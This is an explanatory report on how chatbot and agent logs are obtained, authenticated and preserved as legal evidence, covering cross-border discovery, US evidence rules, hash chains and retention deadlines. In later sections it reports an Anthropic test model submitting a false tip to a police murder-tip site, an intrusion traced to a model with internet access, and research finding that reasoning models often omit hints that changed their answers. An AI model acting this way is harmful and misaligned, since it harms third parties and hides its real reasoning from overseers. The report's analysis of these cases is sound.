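Neither the EU's new orders nor the CLOUD Act agreements help private litigants, who traditionally use the Hague Evidence Convention of 1970. Under the Convention, a court in one country sends a letter of request to a central authority in another, and a local court there takes the evidence. Countries may refuse American-style requests for documents before trial, and many have said they will refuse at least the broad ones. A request for one agent's log from 3 to 5 March is therefore much more likely to succeed than a request for all of a company's chats.

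Ireland has not joined the Convention. If OpenAI's Irish company is not a party to the case, a foreign litigant who wants its records therefore has to send a letter of request under ordinary Irish law.

American litigants often do not need the Convention to get records from an opponent over whom US courts have jurisdiction. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), a case against a French aircraft manufacturer, the Supreme Court held that the Convention is optional. A judge can order a foreign party to produce documents under the ordinary federal rules, after considering how important and specific the request is, where the information came from, whether another source exists and which country's interests would suffer more. If a US supplier sues a German deployer in New York, the deployer may therefore have to produce its agent's log there despite the GDPR, though it can ask the judge to let it remove names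 first.

Foreign litigants can use Section 1782 of Title 28 of the U.S. Code, which lets a federal court order someone in its district to produce evidence for a foreign lawsuit. They can obtain account data and a provider's own documents this way, but not content that the Stored Communications Act protects. In *Suzlon Energy v. Microsoft* (2011), the federal appeals court for the western states refused to let an energy company obtain a foreign citizen's Hotmail messages for a fraud case in Australia. If the Act covers chatbots, the same rule will apply to chats, and a foreign litigant will do better to ask the user for them.

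China's Data Security Law of 2021 prohibits anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or police force without the government's approval. The Personal Information Protection Law of the same year has a similar rule for personal data. China has joined the Hague Evidence Convention, but requests must go through its Ministry of Justice and can take a year or more. A direct request for chats from DeepSeek, a Chinese provider that stores its users' data in China, is unlikely to succeed.

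US courts do not always accept Chinese law as a reason to withhold evidence. In *Cadence v. Syntronic* (2022), a federal court in California ordered a company to bring 24 computers from China for inspection, despite its objection under Chinese privacy law. The order was effective because the company was a party to the lawsuit and the court could punish it for refusing. When a deployer runs a downloaded Chinese model on its own servers, the model's developer never receives the prompts, so nobody has to obtain them from the developer in China.

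## Checking that the records are genuine and complete

Anyone relying on an interaction record has to check whether it has been altered, whether anything is missing, whether it belongs to the right person or agent, and whether its contents are true. A record can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a retailer produces a log in which its purchasing agent orders 1,000 cases of soap. The log may be unaltered but leave out a later message cancelling the order, or it may be complete but come from a test copy of the agent. If the agent wrote to a manager, "I have cancelled the order", even a complete, unaltered log proves only that the agent wrote those words. The manager needs the supplier's records to find out whether the order was cancelled.

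### What US courts require

Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party offering a record must authenticate it with enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party claims. Judge Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the rules, calls this a low standard in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). A record that meets it goes before the jury, but the other side can still argue that the record is fake.

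The simplest way to show that a record is genuine is through a witness. EDRM's *Evidence Sufficient to Demonstrate that Audio Recording Was Not a Deepfake* (2026) describes a court that accepted a disputed recording based on sworn declarations from two people, who explained how the recording was made and received and stated that the court had the original or an exact duplicate. A user who took a screenshot of a chat could swear to much the same things.

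Since 2017, a written certificate has been able to replace a witness in authenticating many electronic records. Rule 902(13) applies to records generated by an electronic process that produces an accurate result, so an OpenAI engineer could certify how the company's logging works without coming to the trial. Rule 902(14) applies to copies of data, which an examiner usually verifies by comparing checksums of the copy and the original. Under both rules, a qualified person must sign the certificate, and the other side must get notice and a fair chance to challenge it. Standard contracts do not require providers to supply a certificate, so a deployer may need a subpoena to get one.

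Neither certificate proves that the contents are true. A checksum comparison also can't show whether somebody edited the original before the examiner copied it.

A genuine record can still mislead if it is incomplete. Under Rule 106, if one side shows the jury part of a statement, the other can insist on any other part that in fairness the jury should consider at the same time. If a prosecutor reads out a user's question about poisons, the defence can ask for the earlier prompt in which the user explained that she was writing a detective novel, but this only helps if someone kept that prompt.

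### Why a model's output is usually not hearsay

Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. Courts generally exclude it because the other side cannot cross-examine the speaker. Rule 801 defines a statement as something a *person* asserts, so text that a machine produces by itself usually falls outside the definition. Furman also considers the hearsay rule "likely to be inapplicable" to AI output, because nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

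The federal appeals court for the western states applied this reasoning to a map in *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015). Google Earth had placed a marker and its coordinates automatically, so they were not hearsay. A marker that a person had placed and labelled by hand could have been hearsay.

An agent's log contains both machine output, such as the time of a tool call, and people's statements, such as a supplier's email that the agent read. The email does not stop being hearsay because software copied it into the log. A user's prompts are also a person's statements, but if the user is a party, Rule 801(d)(2) lets an opponent use them against her. She normally cannot offer them herself to prove that her account of events was true.

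Many uses of a chat as evidence raise no hearsay problem. If a patient sues because a chatbot told her to stop taking a medicine, she offers the answer to prove that she received the advice, not that it was correct.

Rule 803(6) makes an exception to the hearsay rule for business records that someone with knowledge of the event created at about the time it happened, as a regular practice of the business. A provider's record of why its staff suspended an account could qualify. A customer's prompts fit the exception less well, because customers have no duty to the provider to be truthful.

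Daily Journal's *AI-generated evidence in California courts* points out that under these rules, the more autonomous a system is, the more easily its output avoids hearsay objections. Yet the system can't be cross-examined about its errors as a human witness can.

Using AI to translate or summarize a record can also create hearsay problems. *Magistrate Judge* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Florida rejected a translated text message because the translator had sent the message himself and had used AI to help translate it. A lawyer who has a chatbot summarize a 400-page agent log should expect a similar challenge and offer the log itself.

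### How courts have treated chatbot logs

The Washington Post found at least 12 criminal cases involving AI chats in two years, according to *ChatGPT como testigo* (Racovsky, 2026). ABC 17 News mentions a 2024 Virginia murder trial in which a conversation with Snapchat's AI was key evidence, and a Florida affidavit that quotes a murder suspect's alleged questions to ChatGPT. An affidavit supporting charges does not have to meet the trial rules on authentication, so the Florida example shows very little about how courts decide whether chat records are genuine.

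The best-documented example is the federal arson case against Jonathan Rinderknecht over the Palisades fire in Los Angeles. In April 2026, the judge refused to suppress evidence that investigators had obtained with warrants, including ChatGPT images of a burning city on Rinderknecht's phone (Clough, 2026, *Palisades Fire Suspect Can't Toss Warrants, ChatGPT Images*). The ruling was about the search and did not address whether the images were genuine. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Pushed Back on LA Fire Suspect’s Vision of Burning City* (2026) reports that in June a federal agent who had helped retrieve the ChatGPT exchanges described them to the jury.

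Ding and Weber (2026), in *10 jurors said Palisades Fire suspect isn't guilty*, reported that the jury deadlocked despite the chat evidence, with ten jurors in favour of acquittal. Abel (2026), in *Rinderknecht retrial about to begin in Los Angeles*, reported that the judge was considering restricting the evidence at the end of October, with a retrial about to start.

No reported ruling appears to have decided a serious dispute over whether a chatbot log was authentic. *Heppner* concerned privilege, and nobody denied that the defendant had written the prompts. Lawyers therefore have to argue from social media cases, in which the form of the record matters a great deal.

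| Form of the record | What it can show | Main weakness | Treatment of similar records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | What appeared on a screen | Anyone can change the text in a browser first, and it may omit the context | Courts often accept one with a credible witness |
| User's export | The chats in the account at the time of the download | The user can edit the file, and deleted chats may be missing | No known ruling on a chatbot export |
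| Provider-certified record | What the provider's servers held for an account | It does not identify who was typing | Courts accept these but disagree on how much the certificate proves |

In *United States v. Vayner* (2014), prosecutors offered a printout of a page from a Russian social network with the defendant's name and photograph. The federal appeals court in New York held that the trial judge should have excluded it, because nothing showed that the defendant had created the page. A screenshot of a chat under somebody's name has the same problem unless login data, the phone or private details in the conversation connect it to that person.

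Appeals courts disagree about how much a provider's certificate can prove. In *United States v. Browne* (2016), the court for Pennsylvania and neighbouring states held that Facebook's certificate could prove that two accounts had exchanged messages at certain times, but not who wrote them. It accepted the messages because other evidence identified the author. HaystackID's *Satisfying ESI Evidence Rules and Admissibility Standards* describes a case in which the court for the western states was more generous to the government. That court accepted screenshots that Facebook had taken in response to a warrant, and held that the custodian's certificate also satisfied the business records exception.

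Following *Browne* is safer for AI records because a provider can swear that an account sent a prompt at 9:14 but cannot know whether the account's owner, her teenage son or an agent with her password sent it. If the record is an export, the party who downloaded it should offer to repeat the export while the other side's expert watches.

### Where proposed Rule 707 stands

The rules above do little to test whether an AI system's conclusions are reliable. Rule 702 requires expert testimony to be reliable, but it does not clearly apply when a party offers an AI's conclusions without an expert. Proposed Rule 707 would cover that case. *Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) explains that the version the committee published in 2025 would admit such "machine-generated evidence" only if it satisfied Rule 702's requirements. The committee voted 8–1 to publish it, with the Justice Department dissenting,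 according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

On 7 May 2026, the committee decided not to take the rule forward for now. Its rewritten draft would cover only "artificial intelligence", require advance notice and, in all but exceptional cases, require an expert to explain how the system produced the evidence. This draft would need a new round of public comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that any version would take more than three years to come into effect. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, the committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule is needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

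Opponents of the rule have a reasonable case for waiting. The American Bar Association considers it redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). A witness in U.S. Courts' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) looked for cases in which a party had offered generative AI's conclusions without an expert and had found none by January 2026. But the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties already present AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases, where a defendant may lack the money to challenge it.

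Rule 707 would not affect most chat logs. It covers output that works like expert opinion, such as the wind report an insurer offered in *Malia v. State Farm*, which came from a system that combined AI with storm models (Internet Cases' *Can generative AI turn hearsay into admissible evidence?*). A party who offers a log to prove that a chatbot gave certain advice is not asking the jury to trust that advice. The rule might apply to a safety score if a prosecutor offered it to prove that a prompt was a request for weapons instructions.

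The committee is also holding in reserve a draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes. Someone who alleges that AI fabricated an item would have to produce evidence of the fabrication. The party offering the item would then have to prove that it is more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than Rule 901(a) sets. The draft covers fake text as well as video, but only if generative AI made it. It would not cover a chat that someone faked by retyping it in a browser.

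### Why rerunning the prompt does not verify a log

A judge can rarely verify a disputed chat by entering the prompt again, because a model normally chooses each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random. If an answer has 200 tokens and the model has a 95 percent chance of repeating its choice at each one, the chance of getting the whole answer again is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,500.

A model can give different answers to the same prompt even with random sampling switched off. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab asked an open-weight Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times in this way and got 80 different answers. The answers varied because the server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the group affects how the computer rounds its sums. The researchers rewrote the calculations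 to remove this effect and then got 1,000 identical answers, though more slowly. An outsider who sends prompts to a commercial provider cannot make that change.

The model may also have changed by the time anyone tests it. Providers retire models and revise system prompts, and a log that lists the version only as "default" does not identify what to test. An agent's context is even harder to recreate, because the agent's answer may have depended on a stored memory it has since overwritten or a web page the publisher has since edited.

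Rerunning the prompt is still useful for estimating how likely an answer was. If the provider restores the same model and context and runs the prompt 1,000 times without getting the dangerous advice, the true rate is probably below 0.3 percent (with 95 percent confidence). That makes the disputed chat unusual, but a rate just under that limit would produce the advice almost 3,000 times in a million similar conversations.

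A better test checks the logged answer instead of generating a new one. *DiFR* (Karvonen et al., 2025) compares each token in an answer with the token that a trusted copy of the model would choose, given the same prompt and random seed (the number that determines the random choices). With about 300 tokens, this method could detect almost perfectly whether a provider had secretly used a heavily compressed version of the model. *TOPLOC* (Ong et al., 2025) saves a small fingerprint of the model's internal calculations as it answers, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. A checker can later repeat the calculations and compare them with the fingerprint.

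Both methods require access to the model, so for a closed model only the provider, or an expert it lets in, could run them. They also can't detect every forgery. If someone invented a prompt and ran it through the real model, the fake conversation would contain a genuine answer and pass. The checker would still need evidence that the conversation took place when and where the log indicates.

### What redaction and summaries take away

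Removing names from records makes it harder to show who wrote them. The 20 million ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI had to produce are of little use for proving that a particular person asked a particular question, unless OpenAI can link the conversation back to its account. Redaction can also remove the details that made a passage relevant. In a copyright case, a journalist's name in an answer may be the best clue to which article the model was repeating.

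Redaction changes a file's checksum too, so the edited copy no longer matches the original. The provider can instead calculate a separate checksum for each field, such as the user's name, the prompt and the time. It can then hide the name, leave its checksum in place and let the other side verify everything else. Before calculating the checksums, the provider has to add a secret random value to each field, or the recipient could recover a hidden name by calculating the checksums of likely names until one matched.

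A summary of an agent's reasoning loses more, because it can leave out a hesitation, a rejected plan or the sentence that explains a mistake. A lawyer who quotes the summary as the agent's own reasoning overstates the evidence.

Even the full text of a model's reasoning may leave out the real reason for its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions and examined cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of those cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 percent. Newer models may do better, but an investigator should treat hidden reasoning as a lead to check against the record of the model's tool calls.

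### Hash chains

Software can use a hash function to make later changes to a log detectable. The function calculates a type of checksum called a hash. SHA-256, the most common hash function, produces a 256-bit hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one.

In a hash chain, the software calculates each record's hash from that record and the previous hash: *hₙ* = *H*(*hₙ₋₁*, *record n*). Here is a chain for the soap order, with invented four-character codes in place of real hashes.

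| Record | Content | Previous hash | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:02, agent reads email asking for 100 cases | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 09:14:05, agent orders 1,000 cases | 7c1e | b09a |
| 3 | 09:14:06, supplier's website accepts the order | b09a | 42f7 |

If the retailer later changes record 2 to "100 cases", that record's hash might become d310. Record 3's hash depends on record 2's, so it changes too, and the chain no longer ends in 42f7.

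But the retailer controls the log and could recalculate every hash after the edit. It could also drop record 3 and present a valid chain that ends in b09a. The chain therefore proves little until the retailer commits to it by giving the final hash to someone who will keep it. If the supplier received 42f7 that morning, it can tell whether the retailer has since changed or removed any of the three records.

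### Merkle trees

A hash chain is slow to check when a dispute concerns one record among millions, because the checker may have to work through every record after it. A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes every record, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains.

With four records, the software combines *h₁* and *h₂* into *h₁₂*, and *h₃* and *h₄* into *h₃₄*. The root is the hash of *h₁₂* and *h₃₄*. To prove that record 3 is in the tree, the log's owner hands over the record, *h₄* and *h₁₂*. The checker hashes the record, combines the result with *h₄* to get *h₃₄*, combines that with *h₁₂*, and compares the final hash with the root.

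Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof. Proving that one conversation is among 20 million takes about 25 hashes, because 20 million lies between 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) and 2²⁵ (about 33.6 million). At 32 bytes each, 25 hashes take up 800 bytes, and the checker does not have to see anyone else's conversation.

This could have helped in the OpenAI litigation, where the publishers complain that OpenAI replaced more than a million of the chats they had selected. If OpenAI had given them a root for the selected chats at the time, they could have detected each replacement themselves, although they could not have used the root to restore the missing chats.

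Hash chains and hash trees prove that nobody has changed a record since the owner committed to it. They do not prove that the record was true or that the software recorded everything. If an agent deletes a customer file through a tool its programmers forgot to log, the chain will still be valid but will not mention the deletion. If an administrator inserts a false entry before the software calculates the hash, the entry will have a valid hash.

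### Receipts and outside timestamps

A signed receipt adds a second party's record of the transaction. If the supplier's website signs a message confirming that it received an order for 1,000 cases at 09:14:06, anyone with the supplier's public key can check the signature, and the retailer can't later claim that its agent ordered 100. The signature shows which key was used but not who used it, so anyone who steals the key can sign too.

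A model provider could sign its answers in the same way, together with a hash of the prompt, the model version and the time. A deployer could then prove what the model returned even if the provider kept no copy, which would be especially useful under zero data retention. The large providers do not appear to offer a general signature of this kind that outsiders can check.

A timestamp from an outside service proves that a file existed by a certain time. The log's owner sends the service a hash of the file, and the service adds the time and signs the result without seeing the file. Under the EU's eIDAS Regulation, courts must presume that a "qualified" timestamp from a supervised service is accurate and that the data have not changed since.

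A dishonest deployer could still timestamp two versions of its log, one showing an order for 100 cases and the other for 1,000, and later produce whichever suits it. To prevent this, the deployer can send a single root at fixed intervals, such as every hour, to someone who keeps the whole series.

### What companies already use

Companies already use most of the basic techniques, though few apply them to the full text of AI conversations.

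| Method | What it adds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hash-linked, signed log files | Reveals changes after delivery | In use in AWS CloudTrail |
| Merkle trees that outsiders can check | Proves that a log includes a record | In use for website certificates |
| Outside timestamps | Proves that a file existed by a certain time | Commercial services available |
| TOPLOC fingerprints | Links an answer to a particular model and prompt | Used by Prime Intellect when training a model |
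| DiFR checks | Detects a substituted or altered model | Research |
| Provider-signed answers | Proves what the provider's system returned | Proposal, not a standard feature |

CloudTrail, which logs activity in a customer's AWS account, is the most useful of these for many deployers. When validation is on, it delivers a signed file every hour containing the hashes of the latest logs and a link to the previous file. CloudTrail records requests to models on Amazon Bedrock but not the prompts or answers. A deployer can therefore prove when its agent called a model but needs a separate, similarly protected log to prove what the agent wrote.

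The website certificate logs are a good model for AI providers because outsiders can check them for unexpected entries. AI records are private, so a provider would have to publish only the roots and give each customer the proofs for its own records. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, has designed a general system of signed statements and receipts called SCITT. Engineers could adapt it for agents' actions, but it would need wide adoption to be useful, since the retailer gets no receipt if the supplier's website does not support the system.

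### Comparing independent logs

Investigators can compare logs even if nobody prepared for a dispute. A forger would have to make the deployer's, the provider's and the tool owner's records all agree with the false version. In the soap case, the retailer's log should contain the request number the provider assigned and the order number the supplier's website returned. An edited quantity would conflict with the supplier's record of the order.

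Comparing request counts can reveal gaps. If the retailer's log has 212 requests between nine and ten o'clock and the provider billed it for 214, the retailer needs to account for the other two. A litigant can often subpoena those billing figures even when the Stored Communications Act would block access to the prompts. The provider's token count for each request is more useful still, because a log entry of 50 words cannot account for a bill of 6,000 tokens unless the software also sent a long system prompt or document that the log omits.

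Differences between logs can have innocent causes: software may resend a request after a network error, clocks may disagree by a few seconds, and one company may log in Pacific time while another uses UTC. Comparing logs is also a weaker check if they share a source. A deployer's log and a monitoring company's copy of it will contain the same false entry if the deployer's software sent it to both, so the supplier's server log is better evidence than a second copy of the deployer's log.

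## Whether the records arrive in time

An interaction record survives only if somebody notices the incident and stops the deletion before the retention period ends:

*time to notice* + *time to impose a hold* < *retention period*

The retention period and the time to notice both start on the day the system creates the record. Production time, the wait between demanding a record and receiving it, matters only if notice comes before the retention period ends. A litigant with a hold in place can spend a year arguing about production while the provider preserves the record. If there is no hold, a judge may order the provider to hand over a record it deleted months earlier.

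A deployer that can export a transcript in an hour does not need the provider to suspend deletion, because a copy preserves the record as well as a hold does.

### A wrong payment found after 24 days

Suppose a company's AI purchasing agent, which runs on a provider's API, pays several invoices into the wrong bank account on 3 March 2026. The finance team finds the error 24 days later, on 27 March. The company kept no log, so it needs the provider's copy of the prompts and outputs. If a hold takes three days to put in place, it begins on 30 March, and if it takes ten days, it begins on 6 April.

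The retention periods and hold times below are illustrative. Retention periods of zero and 30 days are similar to common API arrangements, and 180 days is close to the minimum the AI Act will set for the logs of high-risk systems.

| Retention period | Deletion date | Hold takes 3 days | Hold takes 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 3 March | Lost | Lost |
| 7 days | 10 March | Lost 17 days before discovery | Lost 17 days before discovery |
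| 30 days | 2 April | Survives with 3 days to spare | Lost 4 days before the hold |
| 180 days | 30 August | Survives with 153 days to spare | Survives with 146 days to spare |

The speed of the hold changes the result only when retention is 30 days. A company that needs three days to get a hold in place must then notice the error before day 27, and one that needs ten days must notice it before day 20. Finding the contract, working out where to send the letter and looking up the request numbers can easily take up the extra week. A company can do most of this before anything goes wrong.

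These calculations assume that the provider keeps the record for the full period. A provider that promises to delete a record within 30 days could delete it on day 20 without breaking the promise. The calculations are reliable only if a contract sets a minimum retention period.

An error that continues for weeks produces records with different deletion dates. If the agent had made a wrong payment every day from 3 to 27 March, a ten-day hold would come too late for the records from 3 to 6 March but would save most of the others. The lost records could be the most useful, because an investigator would look in the record of the first wrong payment for the email or changed instruction that caused the error.

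### The payment tool's log

The agent made these payments through an outside vendor's payment tool, and the vendor keeps its own trace under its own retention schedule. A hold at the model provider does not stop the vendor from deleting that trace, so the company has to meet the survival condition separately for each holder.

Suppose the vendor also keeps its traces for 30 days, until 2 April. The company writes to the model provider on 27 March and gets a hold three days later, on 30 March. It then spends five days going through the transcript to find out which tool the agent called, and identifies the vendor on 4 April, two days after the vendor deleted the trace. If the company had kept a list of the tools its agents could use, it could have written to both firms on 27 March, and holds in place by 30 March would have saved both records.

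How much this loss matters depends on the dispute. The model provider's transcript will often contain the instruction the agent sent to the tool and the reply it received, which may be enough to show that the agent entered the wrong account number. If the money went out twice, the company may need the vendor's trace to tell whether the agent ordered two payments or the vendor's software repeated one. The bank's records will probably outlast both the transcript and the trace, but they will show little more than where the money went.

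The vendor's trace can also outlast the model provider's. If the model provider kept nothing and the vendor kept its traces for 90 days, the company would have until 1 June to secure the vendor's copy. It could then prove what the agent ordered, but probably not why the agent ordered it.

### How long each route takes

Once the record has been preserved, how long it takes to arrive depends mainly on who requests it and whether anyone objects. The table combines legal deadlines with the few measured times available, so its rows are only roughly comparable.

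| Route | Time to production | What protects the record meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Customer export | Minutes for some business chat logs; often unavailable for API prompts | The exported copy |
| Contract request | No general deadline in standard contracts; ten business days is a reasonable term to negotiate | Nothing, unless the contract provides for a hold |
| Discovery from a party | 30 days for a written response; many months if contested | The party's duty to preserve, or a court order |
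| US warrant | No fixed period in the Stored Communications Act and no reliable public average | A preservation letter, for 90 days and usually one renewal |
| European Production Order | Ten days, or eight hours in an emergency; longer if the provider objects | A European Preservation Order, for 60 days and longer once a production request follows |
| Mutual legal assistance | About ten months on average in 2013; six to 24 months in a 2014 survey | A separate preservation request, which may expire first |

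The company in the example probably could not use the first route, because compliance exports for API accounts usually leave out prompts and answers. It would have to rely on its contract, and a negotiated ten-day deadline would then become important.

A hold must also last until the provider hands over the records. If French police investigated the payments as fraud and an American provider began preserving the records for them on 30 March, the usual 180-day hold would end on 26 September. But a treaty request that took ten months would not produce the records until late January 2027.

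The copyright litigation against OpenAI shows how long contested discovery can take. On 13 May 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve its output logs, and on 7 November ordered it to produce 20 million conversations. Judge Stein affirmed the production order on 5 January 2026, 59 days after Wang issued it and 237 days after the preservation order. A record created on the day of the production order and kept for 30 days would have been deleted 29 days before Stein ruled. The 237 days exceed even the 180-day retention period in the example.

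Both figures leave out the start of the dispute. The publishers asked for chat logs in May 2024 and received the sample in December 2025, about 19 months later. A request for one agent's payments on one day should take much less time.

### When nobody notices

Noticing an incident can take much longer than stopping the deletion of records. In July 2026, Anthropic was testing its Claude Haiku 4.5 model by having it make up example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, the model submitted a false tip about seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases or submit "anything destructive",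 but had not ruled out submitting forms.

Anthropic discovered the tip after 72 days, on 28 September, and told the police after 81 days, on 7 October. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

The police had their own copy of the submission throughout, but no reason to look for it until Anthropic contacted them. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that they then found it in the site's tip records, marked as spam. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), the fields for the sender's name and contact details were blank.

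Anthropic found the tip because it still had the test transcripts and was reviewing old ones. Novaknown reports that this review began in July with cybersecurity tests and left lower-risk tests, including this one, until last. If a customer's agent running through an API with 30-day retention had sent the tip, the provider's copy would have expired on 17 August, six weeks before the discovery. The police would have had an anonymous message and little to connect it with an AI model.

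The nine days between Anthropic's discovery of the tip and its notice to the police also matter. Anthropic said it told the police as soon as its technical review was complete, but by the police's account, the company had stopped the test on the day it found the tip. A site that purged its spam after 75 days would have deleted the tip on 1 October, after Anthropic had found it but before the police knew about it. A company can ask another holder to preserve a record before finishing its own review.

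Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) calls the real-world impact of this and similar cases minimal. The delay came from the order in which staff reviewed the transcripts, so it would have been the same if the impact had been serious.

Anthropic took even longer to notice the January 2026 intrusion that led it to scan 481 million transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests but missed a set in which the model also had internet access. Staff found that set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside evaluation group. At least 182 days had passed since the intrusion, counting from January 31 to August 1, so a log kept for 180 days would already have been deleted.

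The wider scan first looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 percent of those it searched, which Claude then reviewed. A search like this is possible only if the company has kept the records, so a company with a short retention period may never notice an incident. A company that reviews its logs every 90 days but keeps them for 30 never checks two-thirds of them.

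More frequent reviews solve this problem if they catch the error. With a weekly review that takes two days, a company would notice an error within about nine days, and a hold that takes three days to set up would be in place by day 12. But a review can miss things, as Anthropic's first search did.

For payments, a check that does not use the AI logs may work better. If the company in the example had compared its bank statement with its approved invoices every morning, it would have found the error on 4 March. A hold that took three days to put in place would then have saved the record even with seven-day retention, and one that took ten days would have saved it with 30-day retention.

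### Does incident reporting trigger a hold soon enough?

Incident-reporting rules could prompt an earlier hold. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

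The report is due as soon as the provider has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. It must normally be filed within 15 days after the provider or deployer "becomes aware" of the incident, as quoted in Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024). Some incidents have shorter deadlines. The table's last column, for general-purpose models with systemic risk, comes from act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

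| Incident | High-risk system | General-purpose model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement of EU law protecting individuals | 2 days | Not listed |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

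Article 73 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but it is unclear whether the 2026 amendments postponed it along with the other duties for high-risk systems. The answer may make little practical difference, because a duty that covers only high-risk systems is hard to enforce before the rules on those systems apply.

A purchasing agent would not normally count as high-risk, and losing a few payments is probably not serious harm to property, but the dates in the example still show how the deadlines would work. A company that noticed the error on 27 March and used all 15 days would report it on 11 April, nine days after the provider deleted its 30-day log. According to the law firm Freshfields, the authorities would then have seven days to take appropriate measures, so they might not act until 18 April. With a two-day deadline, the report would arrive by 29 March, and a hold placed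 within three days would save the log with one day to spare.

The 15-day reporting deadline is too long to protect a log kept for 30 days unless someone imposes a hold before reporting. The deadline is much less of a problem for a log kept for six months, because after allowing 15 days for the report, seven for the authorities and three for the hold, the company would still have about 155 days to notice the incident. But the AI Act's six-month minimum does not require companies to keep full prompts and answers, so the transcript could still be deleted after 30 days while the list of events survives.

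No reporting deadline shortens the time to notice. Anthropic could not have reported the January intrusion before August, whatever the deadline.

One rule in Article 73 resembles a hold. After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate it, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This should stop a firm from quietly replacing a faulty system prompt. The rule does not expressly require anyone to stop deleting logs, and it binds the firm that sells the high-risk system, which may not be the company that runs the model.

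The deployer's first message to the provider is a better trigger for a records hold than the formal report. The AI Act requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to inform the system's provider immediately. According to Freshfields, under the European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, a deployer that gets no answer within 24 hours takes on the provider's reporting obligations. If the deployer includes a hold request in its first message and copies the model company and the makers of any connected tools, the hold starts on the day the deployer notices the incident instead of up to 15 days later.
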